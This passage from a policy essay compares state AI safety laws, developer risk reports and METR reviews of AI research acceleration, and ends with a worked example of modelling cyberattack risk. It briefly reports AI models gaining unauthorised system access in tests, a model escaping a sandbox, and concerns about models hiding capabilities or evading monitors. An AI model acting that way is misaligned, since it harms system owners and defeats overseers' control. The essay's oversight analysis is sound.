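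Developers also have some discretion over what counts as "foreseeable." They can leave out an event they consider too remote to foresee, much as companies under the SEC's climate rule could have left out a severe scenario by judging it improbable. New York's law also excludes harm from information that a model provides if people could find it in substantially similar form elsewhere. This exemption is sensible for a model that repeats a library book, but it is harder to apply when the model gathers facts from many scattered sources and corrects the user's mistakes.

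### What developers publish

Under both laws, a large frontier developer must publish a framework on its website. New York's law requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, uses outside evaluators, protects its models from theft and manages the risks of using them internally. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), California's law requires it to describe how the developer "approaches" these matters, which is slightly looser. The company must review the framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

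When the developer releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and say to what extent outside evaluators took part. It can include this information in a system card, a technical document that developers often publish with a new model.

Neither law specifies what an assessment must contain, and neither requires scenarios. A developer could write that it had tested the model for help with biological weapons, that an outside company had taken part, and that the result was below its threshold. Readers would learn the conclusion and something about the process, but not necessarily what kind of attacker the developer had in mind, how much damage it had considered or which safeguard had to work. Some developers voluntarily publish more.

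Requiring full scenarios would give readers more to examine, but it would also make the requirement more vulnerable to the free-speech argument that stopped California's climate law.

### What goes only to the state

Companies often use their strongest models internally before releasing them. A developer may use one to write software or train its successor, so an accident could happen without any public release. The California and New York laws therefore require large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months by default. In California, a developer can set another reasonable schedule by notifying the state in writing, while in New York the state must agree to the change. Both states exempt the summaries from public records laws, so the public will not see them.

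A company could avoid the duty in the SEC's climate rule by never doing an assessment. The phrase "any assessment" in the New York law could allow the same thing, but the law largely closes this gap by requiring the published framework to explain how the company assesses internal risks, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. A company that then failed to do those assessments would be breaking its own framework, which is itself a violation. Still, the state receives only a summary, which the law does not require to describe a scenario.

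The laws differ more in timing and penalties.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives confidential reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
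| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, then $3 million each |

New York also requires large developers to file an ownership statement every two years and pay a share of the office's running costs. A regulator with its own income depends less on the state budget to pay the staff who read reports. From 2028, the office will publish an annual report with anonymised information about incidents.

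### Redactions, false statements and penalties

Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The New York law requires a developer to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and to keep the full version for five years. If a developer says it removed two pages on biological tests, readers at least know that the tests exist. Readers of climate reports rarely learn what is missing, because a company that leaves out its worst scenario does not have to disclose the omission.

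New York also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. The attorney general can seek penalties for false statements, missing or inadequate documents, unreported incidents and failure to follow the framework. Private citizens cannot sue under the law. California's attorney general has similar powers.

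These provisions support the third route from disclosure to lower risk, in which a regulator holds a company to what it wrote. Climate rules seldom gave regulators such a direct way to penalise a company for not carrying out its plans. But the AI provisions may encourage boilerplate, because it is much harder to catch a developer breaking its framework if the framework promises "appropriate testing" than if it promises a particular test every month. Similarly, an investigator can prove that a company misreported a test score, but "we consider the risk low" is an opinion that the company may sincerely hold.

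A developer can also weaken a promise before breaking it, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The fines are unlikely to deter a large company. For a developer at the $500 million revenue threshold, a $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, and for the biggest developers the share is far smaller. EU fines can reach 3 per cent. The state laws therefore rely heavily on embarrassment, which works only if someone notices the breach.

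### Has federal law replaced the state laws?

Congress has considered overriding the state laws but has not done so. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would have suspended state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they and others introduced the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the act would set national standards for catastrophic risk assessments, independent audits and incident reports, to avoid a patchwork of state rules. The sponsors' summary, as reported there, does not mention scenarios.

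On 29 September the leading developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. The accord cannot displace a state law. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported on 2 December that the industry's calls for regulation that autumn had produced "no new laws". SB 53 therefore remains in force, and the RAISE Act is due to take effect in January.

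### Amodei's proposal for mandatory risk assessment

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a much stronger federal law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) bases the law on five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and control over the pace of progress.

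The first principle would change when developers assess risk, requiring an assessment each time they began training a frontier model or started using one internally (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Developers would also have to disclose serious incidents and share sensitive information with independent evaluators or regulators. Assessing a model before training matters because the developer has not yet spent the money to train it. The British teams similarly found that climate risk got more attention when they tied it to an investment decision that managers still had to make.

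As Stanton describes it, the proposal specifies when a risk assessment is due and who reads it, but not its form, so a developer might submit only a conclusion. The other principles would make a bare conclusion harder to defend. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test each model for dangers including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the government could block its training or release. Embedded evaluators would have roughly the access of an employee, which no climate regulator has had, so they could ask what scenario a conclusion of "low" risk was based on.

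OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, published their own proposal the same day. VandeHei and Allen report that it would require developers to prove that their safeguards work before their models cross each new capability threshold. To do that, a developer would almost certainly have to describe what the safeguards are supposed to stop.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. He argued that big developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that the plan would not work for the many small custom models businesses are now building.

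Experience with climate disclosure gives this objection some support. In New Zealand the highest reporting costs mostly fell on organisations new to the work, and the government responded by exempting more than half of the organisations covered. A size threshold can solve much of the problem, and the state AI laws already reserve their heavier duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A threshold based only on computing power would be less reliable, since the drafters of the EU Code expected it to capture many more models over time. But exempting small developers has a drawback. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that users can download and strip of their safeguards.

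In October *Politico* published a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. Amodei's November outline, by contrast, would let the government block a release. A duty to assess risk could mean anything from a one-line conclusion to a full set of scenarios, so lawmakers who take up these ideas will need to check the wording of any bill that follows.

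Democrats, who take control of Congress in January 2027, have promised AI legislation. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expected the Trump administration to veto whatever they passed.

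## What AI companies have disclosed so far, and what outside reviewers found

Listed companies in the United States must describe their most significant risks in an annual filing called a 10-K, and they can face fines or lawsuits if they mislead investors. This requirement wasn't designed for AI, but it covered significant AI risks before California and New York passed their laws. Some frontier developers also publish their own risk reports, which outside reviewers have begun to check.

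### What companies tell their investors

Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 10-Ks from over 7,000 companies for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning". The share of companies that mentioned AI among their risks rose from 4 per cent in filings for 2020 to 43 per cent in filings for 2024, with most of the increase after 2022. About a quarter of all companies listed AI as a risk without mentioning it in the description of their business.

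The team then read 444 sentences about AI risk from the ten largest listed US technology companies and 40 others chosen at random, half of which had only just begun to mention AI as a risk. Companies most often mentioned legal and competitive risks, such as the cost of complying with the EU's AI Act or falling behind rivals. When they mentioned harm to society, they often meant fraud or cyberattacks by other people. The researchers found no disclosures about dangerous AI capabilities, even though the ten technology companies included Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which all develop advanced models.

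They also say boilerplate is common in every group, but they did not measure it systematically, whereas climate researchers have done so for company reports. Meta, for example, wrote of "significant risks involved in developing and deploying AI", a phrase that an airline or the jam maker could use unchanged. Part of the problem is that the rule only requires a 10-K to cover risks to the company and its investors, so a company can leave out harm to other people unless it expects that harm to cost it money. Fear of lawsuits may also discourage companies from admitting weaknesses in their products.

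*Disclosure of AI-related impacts, risks, and opportunities*, by Allison-Hope, Beech and Bell for the non-profit Partnership on AI, reviews more than 200 financial, sustainability and AI reports from 25 technology companies and 25 others, using the latest versions available in July 2025. The reviewers recorded whether each company covered a topic and counted borderline cases as covered. Coverage was still very uneven. Reports from 84 per cent of the companies covered the risk of breaking laws and regulations, but those from only three companies (6 per cent) covered effects on national or global security.

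Allison-Hope and colleagues also found that companies provided no quantitative measures and did not formally disclose the risks of specific AI models. A reader could learn that a company had an AI ethics committee, but not which products the committee was concerned about. Climate reports also gave more information about governance than about specific risks.

### Anthropic's warning to shareholders

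Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was not publicly traded when these studies took place. In October 2026 it filed for its initial public offering. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reports that risk factors take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts them at about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 when Meta went public.

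Anthropic told investors that advanced AI systems could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misused them or let them act with too much autonomy. No climate report in the British or New Zealand reviews described anything nearly as severe. But the warning gives the worst possible outcome without explaining how it would come about, and it is boilerplate in the sense that OpenAI or Google could print it unchanged.

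Other passages are much more specific. Mills reports that Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One model found a password, used it to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed system settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. No competitor could reuse this passage in its own disclosure, and an investigator could check it against computer logs. A developer could also build a scenario from it by asking what would have happened if the system had belonged to a hospital or a power company.

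Mills calls the filing unusually candid compared with those of other companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judges it against how dangerous he thinks the technology is, and argues that it mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger. Candour about extreme risk harms Anthropic less than it would harm most companies. Ortutay points out that the company courts business customers by emphasising safety, so a grave warning can support its brand. The British finance chiefs who resisted publishing damaging climate scenarios had no such advantage.

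The filing also describes catastrophe mainly as a business risk. Anthropic warned, for instance, that a serious incident involving any developer's AI could lead to public backlash and sweeping regulation, which could hurt Anthropic's business. Securities law requires this kind of disclosure, but people outside the company need to know how likely such an incident is and what would stop it.

### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

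Anthropic addresses those questions in a separate series of risk reports, the first of which appeared in early 2026. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit that tests frontier models, reviewed that report's section on automated research, which covered the danger that AI would speed up its own development so much that safety work could not keep pace. In its May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. METR also thought the argument did not account for the possibility that AI would speed up research substantially before it could fully automate the work.

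The second report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August and ran to 186 pages. It covered three kinds of catastrophe: automated research, chemical and biological weapons, and harm from misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions. On misalignment, Anthropic set out specific pathways to harm and divided its argument into eight numbered claims. One is that models are unlikely to have strong capabilities they can hide. Anthropic also listed ways it could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than it believes.

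This format makes it easier for critics to challenge specific claims than a general statement of resilience does. The jam maker could similarly publish separate claims that a total harvest failure was unlikely, that other growers could replace half the fruit and that its cash would pay for the rest. A grower could then accept the first claim and reject the second, and everyone could see how that changed the overall conclusion.

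Anthropic gave its risk ratings in words. A commentary on the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the misalignment rating rose from "very low" to "low". The rating for known types of chemical and biological weapon also worsened, after Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, software that screens for dangerous material. The gap existed during the period of the earlier report, but Anthropic had not noticed it. Publishing the mistake and correcting the old rating is good practice, but the episode also shows that a developer can sincerely report that a safeguard is working when it is not.

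Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found it odd that Anthropic's report did not include cyberattacks among its core threats, though he understood the argument that they may not be catastrophic enough on their own. The EU Code requires its signatories to consider cyberattacks, so Anthropic presumably covers them in its confidential reports to the AI Office. Mowshowitz also notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses most of Anthropic's board, could have requested an outside review of the report but had not.

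### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The most important dispute concerned the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that this means AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Anthropic acknowledged in its August report that AI had considerably sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

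METR also saw a private version of the report, in which Anthropic was less certain. Brinsa reports that the company's central estimate in that version was a speed-up of just under two. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely to be too high than too low, but still thought it plausible that the true speed-up was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

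The public statement was therefore consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but it left out how close the company was to its threshold. Suppose the jam maker had promised to warn its lenders once drought destroyed half the harvest, then estimated the loss at 49 per cent and reported only that it was below half. The lenders would want to know the estimate and how far off it might be.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because such a threshold is meant to give warning before the danger is high.

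### What METR found inside the company

On the same day, METR published a larger study. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing about 15 people and examining internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

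The main public evidence was an index that Anthropic uses to track its models' capabilities. METR estimated that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. These estimates varied far less than the bank climate estimates, but even a small difference could decide whether Anthropic had passed its threshold.

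The threshold also depends on how much of the acceleration is due to AI. METR guessed about 80 per cent. A rough calculation shows why people could disagree. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, the increase is 0.9, and AI accounts for 80 per cent of it:

*1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72*

On that reading, AI has not yet doubled the pace. If progress is instead 2.8 times as fast, the same calculation gives 2.44, well above the threshold. Defining the starting pace differently would change both results. After reading the study and Anthropic's policy, METR's Ajeya Cotra thought the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

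METR had much better access for this study than for its other recent reviews of Anthropic. METR (2026) published a short assessment of the model Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, and Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed in October. Anthropic had different rights over the text each time.

| METR's work in 2026 | Main evidence | Anthropic's rights over the text |
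|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Anthropic's own information, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and a few tests by METR | Could edit the summary, though METR approved the final version |
| Misalignment section, October | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Could redact the review or veto its publication, but did neither |
| Automated research, November | Eleven weeks of access to internal data and staff | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so |

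METR depends on companies for access, which Anthropic offered. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, although developers let it use their models for free. According to its website, METR has also run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Because these arrangements are voluntary, a developer that expects an embarrassing result can decline to take part.

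### The redacted evidence

Readers of the November study could see METR's main conclusions but not most of the reasons for them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed the material because it was confidential and could help other developers move faster.

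This reason is serious, because evidence of why one company's research has sped up may show competitors how to do the same, and the study was about the danger of AI progressing too fast. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and an outsider cannot tell which purpose a particular redaction serves. Mercer's unpublished advice to British pension funds raised the same difficulty.

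The redactions matter more because the evidence was ambiguous. METR said that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it. Other experts might have reached a different conclusion from the same data. Mowshowitz notes that the redactions covered the analysis of bottlenecks, the obstacles that might stop research from accelerating further. He supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena the company.

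METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. A confidential reader with legal powers could also check whether each redaction was necessary.

### A threshold met on expected progress

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic amended its share-offering documents on 2 November to warn that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its findings on 5 November. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in a second amendment that it had met the threshold.

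The company based this decision on expected progress, not on what it had observed in its current models. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had written that it did not think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. Counting expected progress makes sense for an early warning, because a developer that waited for proof from a finished model would have less time to prepare.

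METR's work may have prompted the change, but Anthropic had other reasons to be careful about its wording. By 17 November, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) described a planned sale of 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, or roughly $60 billion. Few documents carry greater legal risk if they mislead readers. Anthropic revised a published risk statement within three months, and outside scrutiny and securities law probably both contributed.

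It is less clear whether the revision changed how Anthropic develops AI. According to Mowshowitz's account of the October filing, Anthropic would accept evaluators inside the company but would slow development only if the rest of the industry did too. He also says that Anthropic's core business plan is to build AI that improves AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Anthropic therefore presents such AI to investors as a commercial goal, while its risk report treats it as a possible route to catastrophe.

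Shareholders' incentives weaken the case for relying on investors. A shareholder who learns that AI has doubled the pace of Anthropic's research may want the company to go faster, since other people would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe.

### OpenAI's pauses and safety cases

At OpenAI, a warning led to a more visible response. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra, a model then in development, might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks, a kind of danger Anthropic had left out of its core threats. Another unreleased OpenAI model had escaped from a sandbox, a sealed testing environment. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company was pausing some frontier training and moving resources to safety.

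OpenAI's response is closer to what a reporting rule should achieve than a revised sentence in a prospectus, because the company named a threshold, described the evidence and took a costly step. But it paused after the sandbox escape had already happened. The pause therefore shows that an incident can change a developer's conduct, but is weaker evidence on whether analysing an imagined incident would have done so.

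In September OpenAI proposed a fuller kind of document called a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to use. Aviation and nuclear power already use similar arguments. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful behaviour. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new and unexpected behaviour makes AI models harder to assess than aircraft or reactors.

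OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the company's current safeguards for three stages of a model's life: research, internal use and public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article, reports that training now takes place without an internet connection. If a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the system automatically stops the job. OpenAI can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

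An auditor could test the 35-second limit with a stopwatch, unlike a promise of "robust monitoring". But the limit does not show whether the safeguard is fast enough. Suppose an escaped model needs ten minutes to copy itself to an outside computer. If the monitor raises the alarm after one minute and staff take two more to give the order, OpenAI stops the model with more than six minutes to spare. If the monitor misses the escape for an hour, the model has time to copy itself however quickly OpenAI then stops it.

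A safety case that included the escape scenario would have to state how quickly the monitor detects an escape and what evidence supports that figure. Anthropic's eleven-month classifier gap is a reason to ask for both. The scenario also points to improving detection before spending more effort on reducing the 35 seconds.

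## How a catastrophic AI risk scenario can be modelled and reported: a worked example

OpenAI can time how quickly it stops a model, but no developer can measure how often criminals will use its model to cause a catastrophe. Developers therefore have to break the path to catastrophe into smaller steps that are easier to study. The EU Code calls for "state of the art" modelling of this kind, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, found no consensus on what the state of the art is.

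### From a story to a calculation

Modellers first write the scenario as a chain of events. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) says that a well-formed scenario includes the initial danger, the conditions that must hold, the events in causal order, the points where a safeguard could work or fail, and the final harm. "Criminals could misuse our model" includes only the initial danger. A fuller version might describe a gang that gets around the model's misuse filter, uses the model to break into a software supplier and shuts down the supplier's customers for two weeks.

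An event tree can be used to calculate the probabilities of outcomes in this chain. It starts from one event and branches at each later step, usually into success and failure, with a probability on each branch. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of the outcome at its end. If drought strikes the jam maker's valley in half of all years and ruins the harvest in half of those years, the company loses a harvest one year in four. The second probability is conditional because it applies only in drought years.

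Touzet and colleagues sketch an event tree for AI that begins when a developer releases, without enough safeguards, a model that can create convincing phishing schemes. The tree branches on whether criminals adapt the model for attacks, whether existing defences detect the attacks, and whether an attack reaches critical infrastructure. Depending on the branch, the outcome is minor disruption or a widespread power failure. A fault tree starts from the power failure and works backwards to the combinations of earlier failures that could cause it.

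The probabilities can come from past incidents, tests or expert judgement. Few relevant incidents exist for catastrophic AI risks, so modellers rely heavily on experts. They often use a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates alone, discuss their reasons as a group and revise their estimates privately. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues ask each expert for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident the expert is that the truth lies between them. This reduces overconfidence, but a single risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and the specific danger.

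Experts can also estimate a whole area of risk at once. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, the panel gave at least a 10 per cent probability of catastrophic harm within five years in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk. However, someone who doubts an estimate for a whole area cannot tell which step to dispute.

Capability tests provide evidence for single steps. A model that finds flaws in real software during a test could probably help an attacker find them too, but the test cannot show how many criminals would try or how much damage they would do. Murray and colleagues therefore ask experts to translate test results into probabilities. A typical question is how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain kind of malware if it had full access to a model that could solve a particular test task but nothing harder.

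### A published model of ransomware

The most detailed published example comes from SaferAI, a research organisation. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. In one, skilled criminal groups break into companies with annual revenue of $10 million to $50 million, steal and encrypt their data, and demand a ransom. Without help from AI, the best guesses give:

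*10 groups × 200 attempts each × 6.4% success × $0.8 million damage = about $102 million a year*

| Number | How the researchers reached it | Range from the 5th to the 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 10 groups | Started from about 700 criminal affiliates and narrowed them down to those that fit the scenario | 1 to 40 |
| 200 attempts | Weighed three rough estimates of 150, 350 and 400 | 75 to 500 |
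| 6.4% success | Multiplied the probabilities of nine steps | 20% to 90% for the least certain step |
| $0.8 million damage | Added average ransom payments and recovery costs from industry reports | $0.3 million to $1.5 million for recovery alone |

Each of the nine steps has at least a 50 per cent chance of success, but the overall chance is low because the attackers must complete all of them.

The team then asked how AI would change these numbers. It approached 43 cybersecurity experts, nine of whom took part. They disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of criminal groups, than about probabilities. Because consulting experts was so slow, the team did it for only one of the nine scenarios. For the other eight, it had a language model play five experts with different backgrounds.

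The team could compare the two panels on the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70 per cent. The human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large as the simulated panel's, so the simulated panel may understate the danger. Jackson and colleagues also point to a circularity in using AI models to estimate the risks of AI models. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) proposes a way to evaluate simulated panels before anyone relies on them.

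Murray and colleagues combined the estimates with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer drew a random value from each estimate's range, calculated the total and repeated this 100,000 times. For criminals using the best AI of October 2025, the middle 90 per cent of the totals ran from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion a year. The top of that range is about 200 times the bottom, and the range reflects only the simulated experts' uncertainty.

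Some of the evidence behind the range is weak. The team had no suitable test of how well a model could help criminals negotiate a ransom, so it used hacking puzzles instead. It reasoned that the cryptography puzzles gave some indication of how well the criminals would encrypt the data. It also assumed that criminals could get past any safeguard, because determined attackers had got past those on leading models. The team advised against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

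The model also reports average damage, which can hide the risk of a catastrophe. An average of about $102 million a year could mean 128 attacks that cost $0.8 million each, or a one-in-ten chance of an attack that costs $1 billion. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that rare, extreme losses need separate modelling and that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm will exceed a given level.

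### An invented example: a billion-dollar cyberattack

The numbers in this example are invented and do not describe any real model. A developer wants to know how often criminals would use its new model in a cyberattack that causes more than $1 billion in damage, the figure in the California and New York laws. It expects 20 serious attempts a year. It puts the chance that its safeguards fail at 5 per cent per attempt, the chance that the attempt then succeeds at 10 per cent, and the chance that a successful attack passes $1 billion at 1 per cent:

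*20 × 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year*

In an average year, the safeguards stop 19 of the 20 attempts. The one that gets through has a 10 per cent chance of success, so an attack succeeds about once every ten years. One successful attack in a hundred passes the threshold, so the catastrophe happens about once in a thousand years if nothing else changes.

A second analyst at the same company makes slightly different choices.

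| Estimate | Milder version | Harsher version | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts a year | 20, counting the groups the developer caught last year | 40, allowing for groups it missed | 2 times |
| Chance that safeguards fail | 5%, from testers who had a day | 10%, from testers who had a month | 2 times |
| Chance that the attempt then succeeds | 10%, against a well-defended company | 30%, against a typical supplier | 3 times |
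| Chance that damage passes $1 billion | 1%, from past attacks | 5%, allowing for an attack that spreads through shared software | 5 times |
| Expected catastrophes a year | 0.001 | 0.06 | 60 times |

The harsher version gives one catastrophe about every 17 years. No single estimate rose by more than a factor of five, but the increases multiply together.

The developer could publish the milder version without stating anything false. It did catch 20 groups, the testers did get through 5 per cent of the time, and past attacks rarely cost $1 billion. It could also truthfully say that its estimate drew on observed misuse, outside testing and historical losses. Readers would not see that the developer had chosen the reassuring option four times in a row unless they knew about the month-long test or thought to ask about missed groups. Even a team with no intention to mislead will often end up with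 the milder version if it picks the figure with the firmest data at each step, because the harsher version depends on things the company has not yet seen.

The choice between the milder and harsher estimates can determine whether a model is judged safe to release. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers first set a limit on risk and then work out how strong their safeguards must be to meet it. Suppose the limit is 0.01 catastrophes a year. If the safeguards stopped nobody, the other three milder estimates would give 0.02 catastrophes a year, so the developer could stay within the limit even if its safeguards failed half the time. The corresponding harsher estimates would give 0.6, so the safeguards could fail no more than about 1.7 per cent of the time, and even the milder version's 5 per cent failure rate would be too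 high.

All four estimates could be at their worst together, because a more capable model may attract more criminals while also helping them succeed and cause more damage. A Monte Carlo simulation that varied the estimates independently would rarely produce a figure near 0.06. Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models treat such estimates as independent, and that this is rarely justified.

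A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose the milder and harsher versions are equally likely to be right. The average of 0.001 and 0.06 is about 0.03 catastrophes a year. An analyst who averages each estimate separately and then multiplies gets a much lower answer:

*30 × 0.075 × 0.20 × 0.03 = 0.0135 a year*

Every average in that line is correct, but the result is less than half the true value because the calculation does not account for the bad values occurring together.

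### Two ways to report the scenario

The developer could describe its analysis like this:

> Criminals could use our models to carry out cyberattacks, which could cause significant harm. We maintain robust safeguards and test them regularly with internal and external experts. After a thorough assessment, we consider the risk of a catastrophic incident low, and we continue to monitor it closely.

This is boilerplate, and the word "low" could describe either 0.001 or 0.06. A more useful disclosure need not be much longer than a page of an annual report:

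> We analysed a scenario in which a criminal group gets past our misuse filter, uses the model to break into a software supplier and disrupts the supplier's customers, causing more than $1 billion in damage. We expect 20 to 40 serious attempts a year, because we caught 20 groups last year and may have missed as many. We put the chance that our safeguards fail at 5 to 10 per cent per attempt; outside testers got past them in 70 of 1,000 trials. We put the chance that the attempt then succeeds at 10 to 30 per cent; the model completed 10 of 50 attacks on a simulated company network. We put the chance that the damage passes $1 billion at 1 to 5 per cent, a range based on the judgement of eight outside experts, with no test to support it. Together these estimates give between 0.001 and 0.06 such events a year. The high values are likely to occur together, so we do not treat the upper figure as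 remote. The result depends most on our assumption about how far an attack would spread from one supplier to its customers. Our main safeguard is the misuse filter. If testers get past it in more than 100 of 1,000 trials, or we confirm one successful attack of this kind, we will switch off the model's advanced cyber functions for unverified customers within 24 hours. We will restore them only when a repaired filter has passed the same test.

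Readers can check or challenge almost every sentence of the second version. An insurer might know from its own claims data that attacks on suppliers spread more often than the experts assumed. A security researcher could object that a simulated network is easier to attack than a real one, or that the testers had less time than a determined gang would have. Neither would need to know how the testers got past the filter, so the developer can leave that out.

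Because the calculation only multiplies estimates together, doubling any one of them doubles the result. The most influential assumption is therefore the one with the widest range relative to its size. Here, that is the chance that damage passes the threshold, which also has the least evidence behind it. More research would help the developer most on this estimate, and readers have most reason to be sceptical of it.

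The final paragraph of the disclosure connects the analysis to a decision. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety frameworks of five large developers with international risk management standards. It found that the frameworks often do not make clear how test results translate into the likelihood and severity of harm, and it recommends that developers specify in advance what actions can follow an evaluation, such as strengthening safeguards or withholding the model. As with the conditions in the EU Code's Model Reports, an outsider can check whether the developer did what it specified, even if the true rate remains unknown.

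### Are the numbers false precision?

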